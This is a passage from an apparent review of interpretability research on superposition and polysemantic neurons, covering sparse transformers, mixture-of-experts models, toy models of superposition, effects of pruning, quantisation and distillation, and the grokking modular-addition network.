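Anthropic's researchers then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Features can't overlap in such a model, so there is no superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that neurons still responded to several features, and attributed this to the loss that language models minimise.

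That loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A model can therefore have a lower total loss over two contexts if it gives the correct token a probability of one half in both than if it gives it a probability of 1 in one and close to 0 in the other.

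Bricken and colleagues illustrated this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D. The features never occur together, and each predicts a different token.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the loss on A is 0. When the neuron is off, the model has to guess among three tokens, so the loss on B, C and D is ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average is ln 2, or about 0.69.

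The advantage of sharing is larger when there are more features. With 50,000 of them, a neuron that responds only to A leaves a loss of ln 49,999 on B, or about 10.8, nearly the same as guessing from the whole vocabulary. If A and B share the neuron, each has a loss of 0.69, and the other 49,998 features are hardly affected. If m of n features share the neuron, the average loss is

[m ln m + (n − m) ln(n − m)] / n

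which is lowest when m is half of n. The best use of a single neuron is therefore to respond to half of all the features, which would make it almost impossible to name.

Squared error doesn't have this effect. In the four-feature example, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities is 0.5 whether the neuron responds to one feature or two. Sparse autoencoders minimise squared error, usually with an L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues turned to them after concluding that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

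### Features that share a neuron by chance

Features can also share neurons even when there are enough for each to have its own and sharing brings no benefit. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) traces this to the network's random initial weights. The paper studies a small network that receives one of n features at a time, represents it with m neurons and is trained to reproduce it.

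At the start, each feature happens to have its largest weight on one neuron. Training strengthens weights in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature depends on one neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start.

Two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the stronger feature pushes the other off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The network can tell them apart, so training has no reason to separate them. The expected number of shared neurons is about

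n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and experiments roughly matched it. The L1 penalty causes the sharing by concentrating each feature on one neuron. It doesn't undo the sharing, because each input activates one neuron whether or not that neuron also represents a second feature.

The result depends on the features never occurring together. If "dog" and "aeroplane" shared a neuron and appeared in the same input, their activations would cancel and the network would reproduce neither, so training would tend to separate them. Even so, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this mechanism as a reason not to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition.

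### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

More recent results on activation sparsity are more encouraging. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained 35 five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained one model for each combination of seven layer widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and five limits on how many neurons can be active at a time (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which at most 8 are active on any token.

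For the automated interpretability score, a language model used its description of a neuron to sort 20 new examples into ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was not. The scores below are averages over 100 neurons, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense model of equal loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
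| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, and limiting the active neurons raised it by another 0.20, which is well outside the margins of error. However, the active examples were more likely to be strong activations, the weakness Elhage and colleagues found in their own test. The task may also be easier for the sparse model. Its neurons are active on about 1 token in 1,000 on average, so text that doesn't activate a neuron will rarely resemble the neuron's concept.

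The researchers also inspected 20 neurons by hand at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story. Some of the weak activations they published are less clear. For example, one neuron activates on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:", but it also activates weakly on "It" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away.

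### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

The main model's circuits for single predictions are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce about 95% of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others represent a hungry character, and those in later layers promote verbs and the word "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

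Across the 16 predictions, the median circuit that reached 95% had 12 neurons. One needed 49, and another did not reach 95% with 50. The smallest had 3 and predicted "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". It was also one of the redundant circuits, since removing it left about 90% of the probability.

These circuit sizes aren't comparable with those from weight-sparse models. Each circuit here explains one prompt instead of a task, and its size counts only MLP neurons, although attention does part of the computation. The researchers didn't measure circuits in their dense models, so the median of 12 doesn't show that sparsity made the circuits smaller.

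Ordinary dense models can have fairly small circuits too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a dense model made a verb agree with its subject. The task and models are different, but the result suggests that single neurons in dense models are more useful for interpretation than commonly thought.

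In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only about the 50 strongest activations in each MLP layer of ordinary trained models. They compared these neurons with the features of transcoders, separate networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. The neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as the transcoders', but over a wider range of activations the neurons scored noticeably worse and responded to several distinct groups of text. Limiting activations after training can therefore reveal interpretable behaviour that was already there, but it doesn't give each neuron a single meaning.

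### The cost in width

Fewer active neurons make a model less accurate, and a wider layer can make up for it. The *Sparse Transformer* researchers fitted their 35 results with

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the layer's width divided by 256. To keep the loss constant, M has to grow in proportion to K^(−0.4). Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as wide.

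That is a small requirement, but it comes from comparing one sparse model with another. A dense model matches the main model's loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model needs. Widening also has diminishing returns. In the widest model with K = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the main model. The formula comes from small models trained on simple stories, all from the same random starting point, and may not hold for larger models.

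### Why width changes the 2023 argument

Bricken and colleagues' example shows that sharing helps when there are too few neurons. With three neurons instead of one, A, B and C could each have their own, and the model could recognise D when all three are off. The loss would then be zero, so sharing could not lower it. A layer of 8,192 neurons trained on children's stories is closer to having enough neurons than a narrow layer trained on text from the whole internet. When the researchers compressed one of the sparse layers into an eighth as many neurons, the mixing returned.

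If only one neuron can be active at a time, everything the layer adds about a token has to come from that neuron. To use both the character's hunger and the word "to", the model needs a neuron for that exact combination. With eight active neurons, it can represent the two facts separately and combine them with other facts. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 neurons from 8,192, compared with 8,192 ways to choose one.

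Allowing more neurons to be active at a time can also make them harder to interpret. Two neurons that can be active together can distinguish all four features if one responds to A and B and the other to A and C. The loss is zero, but both neurons are polysemantic. A small K presumably makes such codes less useful, because a concept that uses several neurons leaves fewer active neurons for everything else. This may be why the dense model scored only 0.667 despite having the same width.

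The two results are therefore compatible. Bricken and colleagues argued that sparsity cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, and a score of 0.866 doesn't show full monosemanticity. The published scores include only one sparse model, so the best value of K for interpretability is still unknown.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already leave most of their neurons unused on each token, to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of separate networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 6% of the experts are active at a time. Using only a few experts lets the model have many more neurons with little extra computation, but any number of neurons can be active within a chosen expert.

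In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the effect in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Dividing the same dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts steadily reduced superposition. The dense network reproduced the features more accurately, although its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. Less superposition doesn't guarantee readable neurons, because features can be fully separate from each other and still not line up with single neurons, as in the rotated network at the start.

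Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how well single neurons in 12 real language models could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than those in dense models, especially when a smaller share of experts was active. Neurons in OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion weights per token, did better than those in a related dense model that uses 7 billion.

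The test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer and the best expert, so these models had more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. The router may already have removed the text on which the neuron was most likely to be wrong, in which case a person would also have to understand the router to interpret the neuron.

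Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence that doesn't depend on this filtering. They looked for neurons that detect specific two-word phrases, checking whether the text that most strongly activated each neuron contained the phrase. They found such neurons for 20.1% of phrases in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and for almost none in dense models. They suggest that the mixture-of-experts model's larger number of neurons leaves room for such specific features. Transcoder features still matched more of the phrases, at 75.6%.

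It is less clear whether a whole expert has one meaning. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts, each based on the 20 texts in which that expert had the largest effect. They then tested whether each description could separate text that used the expert from text that used other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents.

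Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) reached a different conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would be in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, and 10.8 in OLMoE.

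Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why an expert might not specialize in one subject. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering, much as features share neurons in superposition. Training also usually rewards the router for using all the experts about equally, so if a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens over many experts.

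Both studies included OLMoE, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the texts where it had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to choose it. An expert could have one clear role in the texts where its effect is largest and many roles across all the text the router sends it. Descriptions that combined several features predicted gpt-oss-20b's routing better than descriptions based on the tokens each expert receives, scoring 0.49 against 0.30. So people can still partly explain an expert that handles several subjects, but they have to learn a list of roles for each one.

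## Compressing many features into fewer neurons

If a narrow layer has to hold as many features as a wide one, some of them may have to share neurons. Making a network smaller can therefore make it harder to interpret.

### When sharing reduces the error

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that only compresses a list of features and then rebuilds it. The input x holds n features, the hidden layer h has m values, with m smaller than n, and

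h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature is zero on some share of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

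L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden value. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Suppose each feature is active with probability p. If the network ignores a feature, its best output for that feature is the average, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. If the network stores both, it makes no error when only one is active, because the ReLU turns the other's negative output into zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, which gives an expected error of p²/3. Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.031 if the network ignores one feature and 0.003 if it stores both.

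A replication in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) came close to this figure. Superposition began when features were active on about 59% of inputs, and arrangements denser than opposite pairs appeared when features were active on about 25%.

The same tradeoff applies to larger networks. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

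The first term is the error on the feature itself, which falls when the network represents it. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the others. Negative interference doesn't add to the loss here because of the ReLU. In a version without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five hidden values on 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it began to store the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually all the features overlapped.

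### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two hidden values, the network stores two features if all five are always active. If each is active on 20% of inputs, the network stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72°, about 0.31, and with the other two by cos 144°, about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the network reads back

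(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU removes the two negative values, but the neighbours still appear slightly active. A bias of −0.31 would bring them to zero, but it would also lower the first feature to 0.69. The network can make up for this with longer weight vectors. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the first feature comes back as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours as 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0. However, a first feature at strength 0.5 would come back as only 0.28. The bias in trained networks is therefore a compromise, and some interference remains.

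The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the second feature's direction. The hidden layer is then in the same state as if only the second feature were active, at strength 0.62, so later layers receive the same input in both cases. These errors are tolerable only because they are rare. Among inputs with any active feature, only 10% have more than one if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, but 84% do if each is active on 50%.

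The pentagon saves three of the five dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.65), or 2/5. A feature with its own dimension has a share of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2.

Packing five features into two hidden values makes each value harder to interpret. If the first feature lies along the first axis, the first hidden value has weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 on the five features, and the second has 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. A first hidden value of 0.31 could come from a weak first feature or a strong second or fifth. A network with five hidden values could give each feature its own, and would need only 10 nonzero weights to the pentagon's 18. The pentagon network is therefore simpler if we count neurons but more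 complex if we count nonzero weights. The two networks have the same sum of squared weights before the pentagon network lengthens its weight vectors.

Unlike in the rotated network at the start, no rotation can undo this mixing, because five directions can't line up with two axes.

A smaller network sometimes drops a feature instead of packing its features more tightly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it, and the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features. The resulting representation was easier to interpret but less complete.

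### Compressing a readable layer

The toy model assumes that its features exist and occur independently. *Sparse Transformer* tested the idea on features that a language model had learned from text. It trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of its main model's middle layer, whose 8,192 neurons are mostly readable. This is a form of distillation. The new layer had no limit on how many neurons could be active and was trained only to minimise the squared error. Its normalised error was 0.078, where 0 is a perfect copy. A transcoder with 8,192 sparse features reached 0.01 on the same layer.

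To see where each old neuron had gone, the researchers averaged the activity of every new neuron over the tokens on which the old one was active. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. In the other direction, about 150 old neurons accounted for 80% of a typical new neuron. One new neuron, number 310, combined four old ones with unrelated roles:

- one that is active on "own" and promotes parts of the body
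- one that is active on "they" and promotes verbs
- one that is active on "together" and promotes "again" or "in"
- one that is active on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

The figure of 150 follows largely from the figure of 20. If each of 8,192 neurons maps to 20 of the 1,024 others, each of those 1,024 must receive about 160 on average. The figure of 20 is more informative because it is a small part of 1,024 and much less than a random comparison would give. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since up to eight old neurons are active on the same token and the method can attribute to one of them activity that another caused.

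The weights show the same mixing. For each new neuron, the researchers averaged the old neurons' weights, giving more influence to those that contributed more. The cosine similarity between this average and the new neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the data. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of those of the features it encodes. A similarity of 0.60 only partly supports this, because the average accounts for about 36% of the weights' squared length.

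Old neurons that were often active together also tended to map to the same new neurons. The distance between their distributions over the new neurons averaged 0.29, compared with 0.44 for pairs rarely active together, on a scale where 0 means identical. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network tends to represent features that occur together at right angles, where they can't interfere, and places them side by side only when it runs out of room. Eightfold compression may leave too little room for this. The new layer might also combine features that occur together because one neuron can then serve both.

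It is unclear how much of the mixing came from having fewer neurons, because the new layer also lost the limit on active neurons that had made the old ones readable. A dense copy of the same layer with 8,192 neurons would separate the two effects. The researchers tried only one layer and one size, and they did not give the new neurons an automated interpretability score.

### Counting features in ordinary networks

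In most networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and superposition is ψ = F / N, where N is the number of neurons. Four equally active features give F = 4, so in two neurons ψ is 2. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is 2.6 and ψ is 1.3. On toy networks with a known answer, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. The count changes with the size and settings of the autoencoder, so it is useful for comparing networks measured in the same way but not as a literal number of features.

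Bereska and colleagues used it to study dropout. They trained small networks to report whether the number of ones in a group of four bits was odd or even, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. More dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half and lowered accuracy. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks.

This seems to conflict with an earlier argument by Marshall and Kirchner (2024), summarised in *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), that dropout favours polysemantic neurons because a feature spread over several neurons survives when one of them is switched off. Both can be true, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose four neurons represent two features, the first as (1, 1, 1, 1) and the second as (1, −1, 1, −1). There are fewer features than neurons, so there is no superposition, but every neuron responds to both features. Bereska and colleagues suggest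 that this redundancy uses up capacity, so the network keeps fewer features. Since dropout also lowers the n-cut, it can look good or bad for interpretability depending on the measure.

In another experiment, compression did not produce superposition. Bereska and colleagues took transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and squeezed their activations into fewer dimensions. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As the dimensions shrank, ψ rose from about 0.3 towards 1. Further compression lowered the number of features, and eventually the network stopped working. Superposition probably did not appear because these tasks use most of their features on every input, and the toy model predicts no superposition in that case.

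Other measures are less reliable. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) tested widely used measures of polysemanticity and found that most fail a basic requirement when the true concepts are unknown. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), some metrics also do not distinguish shared meanings from shared words. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may be responding only to the word.

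### Weight decay and width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that weight decay can control superposition. They used a version of the toy network with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions, and counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. With strong weight decay, the number of represented features was close to the number of dimensions. A rare feature seldom affects the loss, so strong enough weight decay can shrink its weights to zero. With little weight decay, or with negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features.

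In this case, simplifying the network by lowering its weight norm reduced entanglement, but it did so by removing features. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but they did not test this. For small image models, *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) recommends limiting interference at the narrowest layers but not eliminating it, because eliminating it would make the model perform like a linear network.

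Width has a more predictable effect. If a network represents v features in m dimensions with directions of length 1, their average squared overlap is at least

(v − m) / (m(v − 1))

For the pentagon, the formula gives 3/8, which is exactly the pentagon's average squared overlap. When v is much larger than m, the formula is close to 1/m, so halving m roughly doubles the squared overlap. With 50,000 features, the squared overlap is about 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.002 in 500.

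Liu and colleagues checked this in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions the models use to score possible next tokens. The squared overlaps fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, so the narrower models had more interference. The result doesn't show that the neurons of narrower models are harder to read, because these directions are not neurons.

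Evidence is mixed on whether larger models have less polysemantic neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites toy experiments in which more neurons per layer reduced polysemanticity. But *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports that, by one measure, neurons became less monosemantic as models in the Pythia family got larger. As models grow, the number of features they learn may increase faster than the number of neurons. If so, a smaller model trained from scratch may have fewer features to fit into its neurons, unlike a small layer that has to copy a large one.

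### Pruning and rounding weights

Pruning and quantisation leave the number of neurons unchanged, so they put less direct pressure on features to share neurons, but they can still damage the features.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights and trained new sparse autoencoders on their activations. In Llama 3.2, the share of the variance that the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 0.356 to 0.487 after magnitude pruning removed half the weights, as expected if pruning makes activations more tangled. In Gemma 3, it fell from 0.367 to 0.241 after Wanda removed 60%. But neither pruned model still worked. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rose from 18 to 2,583 in Llama and from 64 to about 111,000 in Gemma. Activations in a broken model may be simple because the model no longer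 distinguishes much.

Borobia and colleagues also report that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, they could match 76% of the rarest fifth of features with a feature in the pruned model, but only 15% of the most common fifth. The autoencoders used to find the features may explain this result. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1–4% of their features, while autoencoders for a dense and a lightly pruned model shared 50–80%. Pruning cannot make a model more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so the second pair of autoencoders probably started from the same weights. Training changes rare features least, so they might match only because they started out the same.

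Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which shortens the network's description. The simplest method divides the range of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With 4 bits, weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.02 become 0.9, −0.64 and 0. Rounding the smallest weight to 0 has the same effect as magnitude pruning.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of two language models and examined the original and rounded versions of each model with the same sparse autoencoder, which was trained on the original. A feature counted as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

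| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

With 7-bit rounding, Gemma's perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of its features changed noticeably. With 6-bit rounding, nearly half changed, but all of them still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with their original activations. Features that never became strongly active were the most likely to change. Pruning 16–18% of the weights had a similar effect on perplexity to 6-bit rounding and damaged mostly the same features.

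These results matter to anyone who interprets a model and then deploys a compressed copy, since the old descriptions may not fit the copy. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) raises the same concern about pruning. But the results don't show that the features became more entangled. If a feature's direction has shifted, it can look damaged when read with the old autoencoder, even though a new one might read it as well as before. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the number of inactive neurons hardly changed at 4 and 8 bits. Duan also used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods may do less damage.

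### Smaller copies of whole models

When researchers distil a whole language model into a narrower one, the narrower model could pack the same features more tightly or keep fewer of them. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue for the second. They estimate the number of features that each dimension can hold as

g = 1 / (q ln(1/q))

where q is the probability that a feature is active. In Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 dimensions wide, they counted about 28,700 features with q of about 0.0076. This gives 27 features per dimension, so the model would need about 1,065 dimensions to hold them all. By the same formula, a copy with 128 dimensions has room for 3,446 features and must drop about 25,200.

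Sarkar and Deka trained copies with five widths from 128 to 1,024. A loss of 0 would mean the copy gives the same probabilities as the original. The narrowest copy ended with a loss of 1.32 and the widest with 0.59. Simple classifiers detected six broad concepts, such as "French" or "legal text", about as accurately from the narrowest copy's activations as from the original's. Sarkar and Deka conclude that this copy lost thousands of fine distinctions but kept the main ones.

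However, they calculated the number of lost features from the formula rather than observing it. The formula assumes that every copy holds 27 features per dimension, which rules out tighter packing. The six concepts would probably be readable whether the copies lost features or packed them more tightly. Liu and colleagues' toy networks could do either, depending on weight decay. Training sparse autoencoders on the copies and comparing their features with the original's would test this more directly.

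Distillation can also reduce the number of layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a copy with six layers instead of twelve. Some of the original's late-layer mechanisms had moved into the copy's upper layers and still worked there, but other components had no direct counterpart in the copy. A circuit diagram of the original is therefore not a reliable guide to the copy, even when both perform the same task.

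## Weight decay and a network that learned modular addition

One of the best-understood neural networks is a small transformer trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights without removing any of them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the transformer does modular addition and concluded that weight decay had pushed it towards a solution they could interpret. It isn't obvious why shrinking weights would have this effect, but this network should be the best place to look for evidence that simpler networks are easier to interpret.

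### Memorising first and generalising later

The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 21 = 121 becomes 8. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from the examples that 8 comes after 7.

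At every training step, weight decay multiplied each weight by 0.999, in addition to the usual update to reduce the loss. A weight that didn't help reduce the loss would therefore shrink by about 63% in 1,000 steps.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues, in *Grokking* (2022), had already found this kind of delay in small networks and named it grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the network never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning any pressure towards simpler solutions during training.

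### How the network adds

The network places the numbers around a circle, where adding numbers means adding angles. Going all the way round brings one back to the start, which takes care of the subtraction of 113. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart. With w = 2πk/113, the algorithm is:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
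2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products to get the angle of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn these into cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

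For 100 + 21 with k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2°, where the cosine is −0.768 and the sine is 0.640. The number 21 is at 216.6°, where the cosine is −0.802 and the sine is −0.597. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.616 + 0.382 = 0.998 and a sine of −0.514 + 0.458 = −0.056. These are the cosine and sine of 356.8°, the position of 8 on this circle.

One frequency isn't enough, because on this circle 16 is only 3.2° away from 8. The network used five frequencies, and the table shows what each contributes to four candidate answers if all five count equally. (In the real network some count more than others.)

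| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

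### What changes during training

Nanda and colleagues used the network's final algorithm to examine earlier stages of training. Their restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output. Their excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs when those five are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has memorised its training pairs, but one that relies on the algorithm should do much worse.

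| | Memorisation (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The embedding and output weights also became concentrated in fewer frequencies, slowly at first and then quickly during cleanup. By the end, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them.

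The algorithm was thus largely in place before the network's answers on new pairs improved, but memorised answers still obscured it. It became easy to read during cleanup, when the weight norm fell fastest. The restricted loss can make the algorithm seem readable earlier than it was, because computing that loss requires knowing the final frequencies. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

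*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason why weight decay would favour the algorithm. Memorising needs larger weights as training pairs are added, while the algorithm needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the algorithm can therefore reach a low loss with smaller weights than memorising can. This explanation correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of pairs.

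Weight decay may also have made one part of the network harder to understand. Two of the four attention heads mainly amplify the embeddings, and the researchers suspect that the network uses them this way because weight decay kept the embeddings small.

### Finding the right basis

None of this is visible in the raw weights, where the embedding looks like a full table of unrelated numbers. The pattern appears only after a Fourier transform, which rewrites each column as a sum of waves. Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that the network's internals were periodic, which suggested using the transform.

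The idea of using a Fourier transform could not have come from the weight norm. A suitably scaled Fourier transform is a rotation, so it leaves the norm unchanged, as with the rotated network at the start.

Looking at single neurons helps somewhat. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow one frequency, so a plot of such a neuron's activation for all 12,769 input pairs shows regular waves. But this plot is possible only because all the inputs fit in one picture. Someone who looked for the few inputs that a neuron responds to, as one would in a language model, would probably not think of a wave.

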